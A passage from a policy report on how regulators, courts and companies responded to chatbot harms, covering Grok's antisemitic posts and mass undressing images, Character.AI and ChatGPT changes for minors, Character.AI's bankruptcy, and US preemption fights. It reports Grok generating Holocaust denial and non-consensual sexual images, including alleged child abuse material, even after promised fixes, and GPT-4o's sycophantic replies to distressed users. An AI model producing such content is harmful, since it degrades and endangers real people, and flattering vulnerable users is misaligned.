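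A bipartisan group of House members led by Josh Gottheimer, Tom Suozzi and Don Bacon wrote to Musk to condemn the posts and ask for an explanation. On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI announced a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, so the department was not rewarding Grok in particular, and it had probably chosen the companies earlier. Still, xAI did not lose the contract over the posts. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon in September to ask why, but neither her letter nor the House members' letter was binding.

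American law gave officials few grounds to act. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, and a slur against a whole people gives no individual an obvious claim for damages. France has stricter laws and responded more strongly as a result. In November 2025 Grok repeated in French a Holocaust denier's claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing criminal investigation of X.

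### Undressing people on request

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to almost any photograph and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result under the original picture, where the person and their followers could see it. One company supplied both the tool and the audience, whereas users of ordinary nudify apps have to find somewhere to publish the images.

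AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even a tenth of that number would be a very large case, but the figure is better read as an estimate than as a minimum. The Center for Countering Digital Hate projected it from a sample of 20,000 images, and some sexualised pictures of children would not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

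In January, X limited image tools on Grok's account to paying subscribers and geoblocked sexualised images where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. X also said it had stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothes. But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when reporters told it the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website.

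| Authority | Action in 2026 | Outcome known by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January | All restored access by 1 February, after assurances from the company |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Open, with no findings |
| California attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January; demanded two days later that xAI stop | No judgment or settlement |
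| 35 US attorneys general | Wrote to xAI on 23 January asking for stronger safeguards | Not binding |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Undecided |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February | No decision |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February | No trial |

The blocks worked fastest. Like Italy's order against ChatGPT, they cut the company off from a market until it offered changes, and they lasted about one to three weeks. They applied only to the service, so xAI could keep training its models throughout.

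### Why Ofcom could not investigate the chatbot itself

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. Its powers come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services where users share material with each other, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could investigate X for spreading the images but could not investigate xAI's separate Grok app for creating illegal ones. The act generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the service has to check users' ages. The British government promised that month to close the gap.

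According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom used its own accounts and devices to test X and Grok in February and March. In October it narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, that the company fixed this at once, and that the investigation will now concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site. After eleven months it had not reached a provisional finding.

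The European case has also been slow, though Vergnolle's review of X's reports suggests that the Commission has plenty of evidence. X has filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. None assesses Grok, and one rates the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for the version that posts on X, but seems harder to establish for the separate app.

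An investigation and a lawsuit could both affect how Grok is trained. The Information Commissioner's Office is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok. Its powers resemble those of the Italian Garante, so it could in principle restrict the data xAI uses. The lawsuit accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. If a court accepted that, it would have good reason to order the removal of the material and perhaps the destruction of models trained on it. Such an order would be a clear counterexample to the claim about frontier training. The accusation is so far unproven, however, and a developer could delete such images without losing data it needs for other abilities.

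The money at stake is small compared with the cost of training. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a share sale. That is about $525 million at the exchange rate Cook and Chan use, or 2.6% of the $20 billion they give as the cost of one xAI data centre in Mississippi.

### From the image to the tool

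Older laws on sexual deepfakes punish publication, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove images applied to X only from May 2026. After the Grok images, legislators turned to the steps before publication. Britain's Parliament had already passed a law making it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but the government had not brought the offence into force. The scandal sped that up, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

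The British government also announced its ban on undressing tools before the Grok images attracted wide attention, in December 2025, and said in January that it would add the ban to its Crime and Policing Bill. Supplying a tool designed to undress people would become a crime. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, reports doubts about whether this would cover a multi-purpose system such as Grok. An offence based on what a tool is designed for works well against sellers of nudify apps, who advertise that purpose, but gives the maker of a general assistant an obvious defence. In the United States, xAI is already contesting Minnesota's ban.

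The same British bill creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The government proposed it in February 2025, almost a year before the Grok images, because offenders were adapting free image models to produce child abuse material. The definition includes programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating such material, so it can cover a model's weights. It can also cover the small add-on files that offenders train on pictures of a particular child and attach to an ordinary model.

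Someone who fine-tunes a model for this purpose commits the crime before any image exists. The offence therefore limits training itself, the highest of the four grades, but no legitimate company trains models for this purpose. The offence does not cover a general model that offenders misuse, because it was not "made or adapted" for abuse. The bill affects legitimate developers mainly through a separate provision that lets authorised testers check whether a model can produce such material. Testing had been legally risky because a successful test creates an illegal image.

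### The EU ban and general-purpose models

The EU's response came closest to covering general models. The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a ban on undressing tools. Parliament and the member states added one after the Grok images, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the widespread use of systems that generate such material as a reason for the change, so the ban was a response to harm.

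The AI Act ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent, and all child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its AI system is intended to produce this material. It also breaks the law if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it has failed to install reasonable and adequate safeguards (quoted in full in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

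Suppose a company adds an image editor to a general assistant. It doesn't advertise the editor for undressing people, but testers find that ordinary requests to undress someone in a photograph succeed one time in twenty. Because this outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, the company has to show adequate safeguards or keep the editor off the European market. It would also have to respond when users get around those safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models.

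The ban therefore applies to products built on frontier models, and on the four-grade scale it is a light condition on training. The regulation's introductory text says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. It lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, but also filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. A company that hosts its own chatbot could choose filters and leave the model unchanged.

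Companies that publish their models' weights have fewer safeguards to choose from, because anyone who downloads a model can remove the filter around it. The main safeguards left are data cleaning and refusal training, and users can partly undo refusal training by fine-tuning. The regulation says that corrective measures should take open releases into account, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. This could change how some developers build image models. It would hardly slow the growth of general capability, because models don't need nude images to learn skills such as programming and mathematics.

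The ban also leaves out much of what made Grok notorious. The regulation excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if their intimate parts are not visible, so it generally doesn't prohibit a fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. A private person who makes a fake at home is not a "deployer" under the act, and only national criminal law can punish them.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites still accessible in the EU on 3 December. One day is too short to judge the ban, but many of these sites operate from abroad and will be hard to fine. The Commission seems to expect this difficulty, since it asked Apple, Google and Meta on the first day how they keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Vergnolle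 doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. The ban does add something, because it applies to the tool's provider even if no platform spreads the images.

### One chatbot, two responses

The response in January 2026 was much stronger than the one in July 2025, although the owner, the chatbot and the social network were the same. The clearest difference is that the images had identifiable victims. A woman who found an image of herself undressed, posted under her own photograph, could complain to the police, and a regulator could cite her case. Many countries had already made sharing such images a crime, and possessing sexual images of children is illegal almost everywhere. Ofcom and the attorneys general could start from those laws. After the antisemitic posts in July, officials in most countries would first have had to argue that a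 chatbot's opinions were illegal.

Duration also mattered. xAI ended the July episode in less than a day, before most authorities could have responded, while the images kept appearing for weeks and X at first responded by charging for the tool. Some regulators may also have been less patient with a company that had embarrassed itself before. Two episodes are too few to separate these causes, but the cases in Turkey and France suggest that existing law matters a lot, since both countries acted against Grok's text where it was already criminal.

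As a customer, the Pentagon behaved the same way both times. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the department's networks.

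## What the companies changed, and what happened to training

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT about five weeks after the Raine family sued it and before the first state law on companion chatbots, New York's, took effect. Companies often changed their products before a statute required it, so a review of statutes alone would understate what the harms led to and could miss an effect on training.

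A company can change who may use its chatbot, what the interface shows, the system prompts and filters around the model, and the model's post-training. It can also change its pretraining or buy less compute, and only these last two changes would slow frontier training much.

### Shutting minors out, or sorting them

Character.AI made the largest change to access. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November and could chat for only two hours a day until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025). It also applied outside the United States, since Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes the same restriction.

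No American law required Character.AI to end open-ended chat for minors. California's SB 243, signed sixteen days earlier, still let minors use companion chatbots, and Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter AB 1064. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In doing so, it acknowledged that better filters might not be enough. Several lawsuits were also pending, and senators had proposed a federal ban the day before, so it is impossible to say which pressure mattered most. The company did not exclude minors altogether. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that they could still use a feature called Stories.

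OpenAI continued to allow teenage users but began to treat them differently. It released parental controls on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Chalfant had described the company's plans for teenagers that month as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation. In July 2026 OpenAI expanded its parent alerts to cover more emergencies, including when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity.

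In January 2026, OpenAI started estimating which accounts belong to minors (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). SB 243, which had just taken effect, did not require this. In Italy, however, the Garante had required OpenAI in 2023 to plan age verification. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort its users by age, since doing so can make it easier to sell a less restricted product to adults. Nine days after it announced age prediction, OpenAI (2026) linked the system to a planned version of ChatGPT for adults, with more freedom and fewer refusals.

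### Reminders, filters and routing

On the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Before it closed open-ended chat to teenagers, it planned parental controls, a link to a suicide helpline when a conversation turned to self-harm, and a reminder for all users after an hour of chatting (TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*). SB 243 requires reminders only every three hours and only for known minors, which is less than the company was already doing. But the law also binds competitors and makes it harder for Character.AI to go back.

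A week after the Raine lawsuit, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to pass some conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which spend longer on a reply and, according to OpenAI, follow safety guidelines more consistently. This takes only a little more computing power. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 imply that at most 0.09% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania or heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If a reasoning reply cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, passing on all of those messages would raise the cost of running ChatGPT by about 0.8%. False alarms would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company that also pays for frontier training.

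### Retraining GPT-5

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained to handle users' distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with the one from seven weeks earlier. In conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that met OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93%. In conversations about unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, it rose from 51% to 98%.

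These automated scores exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

The addendum also gives some evidence on whether this kind of retraining makes a model less capable. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Differences that small may be partly chance, and OpenAI may have changed other things in the same update. Even if the retraining caused the whole drop, a drop of that size would be a minor flaw in one model and would not have delayed the next one.

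OpenAI made a more lasting change when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which made a response to harm part of development. No statute required this, and the state attorneys general did not ask companies to test for sycophantic and delusional replies until December. But OpenAI announced no pass mark, and it can drop the tests because they are voluntary. A law requiring the same tests would be a condition on training, whereas the retraining and the new tests are at most an indirect effect.

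### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model at issue in the Raine case. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to its agreeable style, which is close to what the attorneys general complain about. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Business customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page, and other firms that had built it into their own software kept access at that time.

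OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so this could still have meant several hundred thousand people. The lawsuits gave the company another reason to retire the model, but no court or statute had required it to. OpenAI also said it could retire GPT-4o because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth that users had missed. Retiring a model that families blamed for deaths therefore meant moving its users to newer, more capable models, which required more training.

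The table lists laws and bills that ask for something similar to what the companies did. In most cases the company acted first.

| Change | Date | Comparable law or bill |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls on ChatGPT | September 2025 | CHATBOT Act, not enacted |
| Retraining of GPT-5 on distress | October 2025 | New York's ban on flattering minors, from January 2027, gives a reason to retrain |
| End of open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | November 2025 | GUARD Act, not enacted |
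| Age prediction on ChatGPT | January 2026 | Colorado and Georgia, from 2027 |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | None |

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI has suffered more than any other operator. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company's accounts suggest that the lawsuits were not the main cause of its collapse. The figures below come from Adams's declaration to the court, as reported by 404 Media and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2026 averages are calculated from eight-month totals.

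| Item | Dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | 13.8 million |
| Compute, 2025 | 10 million |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | 7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | 5.3 million |

In all three years, compute alone cost more than Character.AI's peak revenue. In 2024 it cost more than twice as much, and Garcia did not sue until October of that year. Even with peak revenue and the lower costs of 2026, compute and salaries would have left the company about $4.2 million short each month before legal costs. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them. This admission is more credible because a company in this position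 might prefer to blame its opponents.

Ending open-ended chat for minors probably cost the company little compared with its total losses. If minors brought in 10% of peak revenue and all of them left, the company lost about $530,000 a month in revenue. In August 2026, its total losses were $8 million to $9 million a month.

The lawsuits may still have done damage that these figures don't show. Koebler argues that many AI companies have high costs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic survive them by repeatedly raising money, while Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue. Investors may have been reluctant to put more money into a company that parents blamed for their children's deaths. Character.AI also had other problems. Its founders had returned to Google, and many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

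At Character.ai's bankruptcy auction at the start of December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)), including $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that the app stop using its characters, bid $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The two bids total about 5% of Character.ai's $1 billion valuation in 2023. A judge still has to approve the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

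If the judge approves them, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the service will continue without interruption. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for a sale, none of which appeared in the 48-page draft contract. Excluding minors' data appears to give them part of what they wanted. The company also asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, so families with claims over past injuries would mostly have to pursue what remains of the old company rather than the new owner.

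### A company that stopped pretraining

Character.AI eventually gave up pretraining. Its founders had hoped to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. Futurism reported that by 2025 Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, was saying the company had abandoned that aim and increasingly relied on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama.

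The timing suggests that Garcia's lawsuit did not cause this shift, which began after Google rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Adams also listed using open models as one of the ways the company saved money. If the lawsuit had caused the shift, it would show that a response to harm had reached pretraining, though not at the frontier. DeepSeek and Meta had trained those open models anyway and did not need Character.AI as a customer, so its bankruptcy gives them little reason to train less.

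### Looking for a slowdown at the frontier

No public evidence shows that a frontier developer cancelled, delayed or shrank a training run because of a suicide, a deepfake or a rule about minors. Meta's eleven-month pause in Europe comes close, but it concerned one source of data and did not follow an injury. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after poor results in alignment tests, but that stopped a release rather than a training run.

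Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, so their securities filings are a sensible place to look for effects on training. SpaceX's filing put the legal risks connected with Grok far below the cost of a single xAI data centre. However, a developer could postpone a training run by a month without having to tell investors, so the absence of reported delays is weak evidence that none occurred.

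Capabilities have also kept improving quickly. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

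This growth rules out a halt to frontier training and makes a large, lasting slowdown unlikely, but the lawsuits and product rules could still have had some effect. At METR's rate of growth, a seven-week delay for the leading developers, as in the earlier example of a company that closes minors' accounts, would have reduced the longest time horizon in November from about 37 hours to the actual 27. METR would still have found a doubling time of 3.6 months, because a single delay moves the whole curve later without making it less steep. Better algorithms and stronger competition could also have hidden a loss of computing power. The harms may even have sped up training slightly, by giving developers a reason to replace old models sooner.

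A better test would compare developers with different exposure to the lawsuits. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of consumers, including teenagers, while a developer that sells mainly to businesses faces fewer claims of this kind. Suppose both companies' spending on chips grew 2.5-fold in the year before the Raine lawsuit, and in the following year OpenAI's grew 2.2-fold while the other company's again grew 2.5-fold. OpenAI's spending would then be 12% below its expected level, a delay of about seven weeks, and the lawsuits would be one plausible cause.

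Even that comparison would be unreliable, because there are only a few frontier developers, and chip shortages or a failed product could account for a gap of that size. If OpenAI slowed down, its competitors might also speed up to take its customers, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The most useful evidence would be the training schedules and budgets developers wrote before August 2025, compared with what they did afterwards. Such documents might emerge in the California cases against OpenAI, where the Raines already accuse the company of rushing its tests of GPT-4o.

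## Federal preemption and the line between development and use, 2025 and 2026

While states were passing laws on chatbots and frontier models, the White House and some members of Congress tried to override them through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The first attempt, in 2025, did not distinguish between developing AI and using it. Two of the later proposals would have stopped states from regulating development but left them much of their power over products. These proposals would have turned the distinction between development and use from a way of describing laws into a legal boundary.

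| Text | Operative words | State laws that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years of laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI | General laws that treat AI like anything else; laws that remove obstacles to AI; criminal provisions |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge state AI laws; penalise states with "onerous" ones | All of them, until a court rules or a legislature gives way |
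| White House framework, March 2026 | "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development" | General laws, including ones on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; rules on a state's own use of AI |
| Senate package, June 2026 | "Subject-matter" preemption | AI laws on subjects that the package doesn't cover |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, for three years | General laws; common-law remedies; rules on activity from deployment onwards |

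### The moratorium and its defeat

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) explains that preemption normally replaces state laws with a federal standard, while a moratorium only pauses state power for a time and need not set such a standard. The moratorium would have prevented New York from enforcing its companion chatbot law, which the state had enacted two weeks before the House vote. State laws criminalizing deepfakes were safer because the moratorium made an exception for criminal provisions.

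Under the Senate's version, states that enforced AI laws risked losing federal broadband funds. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) checked both versions against existing state laws, including laws on children's online safety. It concluded that the wording was broad enough to also threaten rules on social media algorithms and data privacy.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate. Their version of the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted child-safety laws, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost immediately, arguing that Congress should not block the states before it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to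 remove the moratorium.

Child-safety groups had warned that the moratorium would eliminate state protections without replacing them, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, which also lists governors and consumer advocates among the opponents. The margin of the vote exaggerates how one-sided the dispute was, because after the compromise collapsed, senators had little reason to support a measure that was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. In November, House leaders proposed adding a freeze on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, as Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law* (2025) reported, but Congress did not enact that either.

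### An executive order and a blueprint for Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Within days, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that an order can't repeal a state statute. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more.

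The order also directed White House officials to draft a law for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, the siting of data centres or a state's own purchases of AI. These exceptions applied only to the draft law, so under the order's terms the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Businesses had opposed the original act from the start, so the federal lawsuit was probably only one reason Colorado replaced it.

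The White House published the recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI, so the states' power over training would not pass to a new regulator.

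The framework is less clear than its headings suggest about whether states would keep their chatbot laws. Its exception for child protection covers "laws of general applicability", such as a ban on child sexual abuse material that applies whether or not AI made the picture. California's SB 243 applies only to chatbots, so it may not qualify, but the same clause also mentions "particular laws to protect children", which might cover it.

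Two other limits in the framework could affect laws on products. States could not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for anything that is lawful without it. Davis Wright Tremaine asks in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) whether a duty to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot would count as such a burden. States also could not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. The law firm sees a conflict with product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for misuse it should have foreseen. For example, a carmaker whose brakes fail above the speed limit can be liable even though speeding is illegal. A suit like Megan Garcia's might survive, because no third party had to break the law for her son to come to harm. A claim against the maker of an image model that a customer used to produce abuse material would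 be more likely to be barred.

One recommendation in the chapter on children does concern training. Under it, Congress would affirm that existing privacy protections for children apply to AI, including limits on collecting their data to train models. Concern about children would then lead to a light condition on training, though mostly by confirming existing law.

### Online safety in exchange for preemption

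In June 2026 the White House offered to support several technology bills if Congress would override some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, led the negotiations. Her office wanted the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital replicas of people. Her office described the preemption as based on subject matter, which Biometric Update takes to mean that the federal package would override only state AI laws covering the same areas.

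This would have nearly reversed the boundary in the March framework. On 17 June Blackburn listed the subjects that states could no longer regulate (MLex (2026)). The first was children's online safety, and others included creators' intellectual property and bias in the training of AI systems. SB 243 could therefore have been preempted, while SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, would probably have remained in force. Whether children would have benefited depends on how the federal rules compared with the state rules they would have replaced.

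The offer also divided supporters of preemption. Ash Johnson of ITIF told Biometric Update that tying preemption to bills Congress was still debating could sabotage all of them. The James Madison Institute urged the administration to walk away from what would be "a Pyrrhic victory", because it thought the child-safety bills would restrict online speech. Broadband Breakfast reported that, as of 29 November, none of the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year had been a statute.

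### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June, four days before Axios reported on the Senate negotiations. Unlike the framework, the draft defines the boundary between development and use. A developer is whoever sets the objectives for training or fine-tuning a model and carries out or directs the work. Development is everything the developer does to the model before deploying it, including the tests used to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment begins when someone makes the model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

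That last definition leaves it unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the line between development and deployment among the draft's open questions. Under a definition elsewhere in the draft, a company deploys a frontier model only when it gives a third party access. The preemption section doesn't mention third parties, so a laboratory that lets its own engineers write code with a new model may already have deployed it. If so, states could regulate internal use, which is probably not what the sponsors intended.

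The draft would replace the state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by federally licensed organisations, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. DLA Piper's *US Federal* finds that these sections borrow heavily from the frontier laws of California and New York, and that the closest parallel for the audits is in Illinois. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the audit rules. On the four-grade scale, the draft would thus keep light conditions on training but bar states from imposing heavier ones. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that this turns a floor for state legislation into a ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

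Both the freeze and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. At the roughly tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the effective computing power available for AI would increase about a thousandfold before states could act again.

### Three state laws under the draft's rule

SB 243, the companion chatbot law, applies to operators. It would survive preemption because the draft expressly exempts rules on offering a product that contains a model. New York's ban on flattering minors would also survive, even if a developer had to retrain a model to comply, because the ban concerns what the product does, not how the company built it.

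California's September 2026 law on risks to children is more exposed to preemption. If developers must complete its risk assessment before release, the law regulates testing that the draft counts as development. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to a critic of the draft, stresses that the freeze covers the development of AI *models*, a narrower category than AI in general. California could therefore argue that the freeze doesn't reach its law, which deals with chatbots, products made from models.

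A state law against publishing sexual deepfakes would easily survive preemption, since it punishes a user for something that happens after deployment. A state law could fare differently if it copied Britain's proposed offence of making or adapting an image generator to produce child abuse material. The draft counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, so the state might have to drop the part of the offence that covers fine-tuning and rely on its general laws against abuse material, which the draft does not preempt.

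California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about the data used to train their models (Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office lists it among the laws the draft would preempt, along with part of a law on watermarks. California could argue that AB 2013 regulates deployment, because a company owes the disclosure only if it offers its system to Californians. That argument has some merit, but a duty to describe training looks like a rule on development, and a court might give weight to the sponsors' stated intent.

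ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the line between development and use is intuitively appealing but unworkable, because all the core safety work happens during development. That is overstated, since filters and age checks come later. A state could also still penalise a company whose chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, which would give the company a reason to fix the model. The objection is stronger for catastrophic risks, where a penalty after the event comes too late and rules on testing matter most.

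### Shelter for all state laws, or only for some

One reading of these events is that anger over harm to children protected state regulation as a whole, and the defeat of the moratorium supports it. Blackburn and the child-safety groups helped remove the entire clause instead of settling for an exception for child safety, which also saved laws unrelated to children. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier laws after that vote, and could not have enforced them if the ten-year version had passed.

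The breadth of the opposition weakens this reading. Governors objected to losing power over any subject, and they might have stopped the moratorium without help from bereaved parents. Colorado's experience also counts against it. In 2026 the state weakened its AI discrimination law and enacted a new law on companion chatbots, so concern for child safety did little to protect an AI law on another subject.

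On the other reading, child safety gave legislators a popular issue to act on while they shielded development. The March framework fits this reading well, since it opens with a chapter on children and closes by barring states from regulating development. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said the framework read like "an attempt to build a larger tent" (Kim and O'Brien, 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that it avoided accountability "under the guise of protecting children". The White House also opposed Utah's combined frontier and child-protection bill while the state's narrower bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced.

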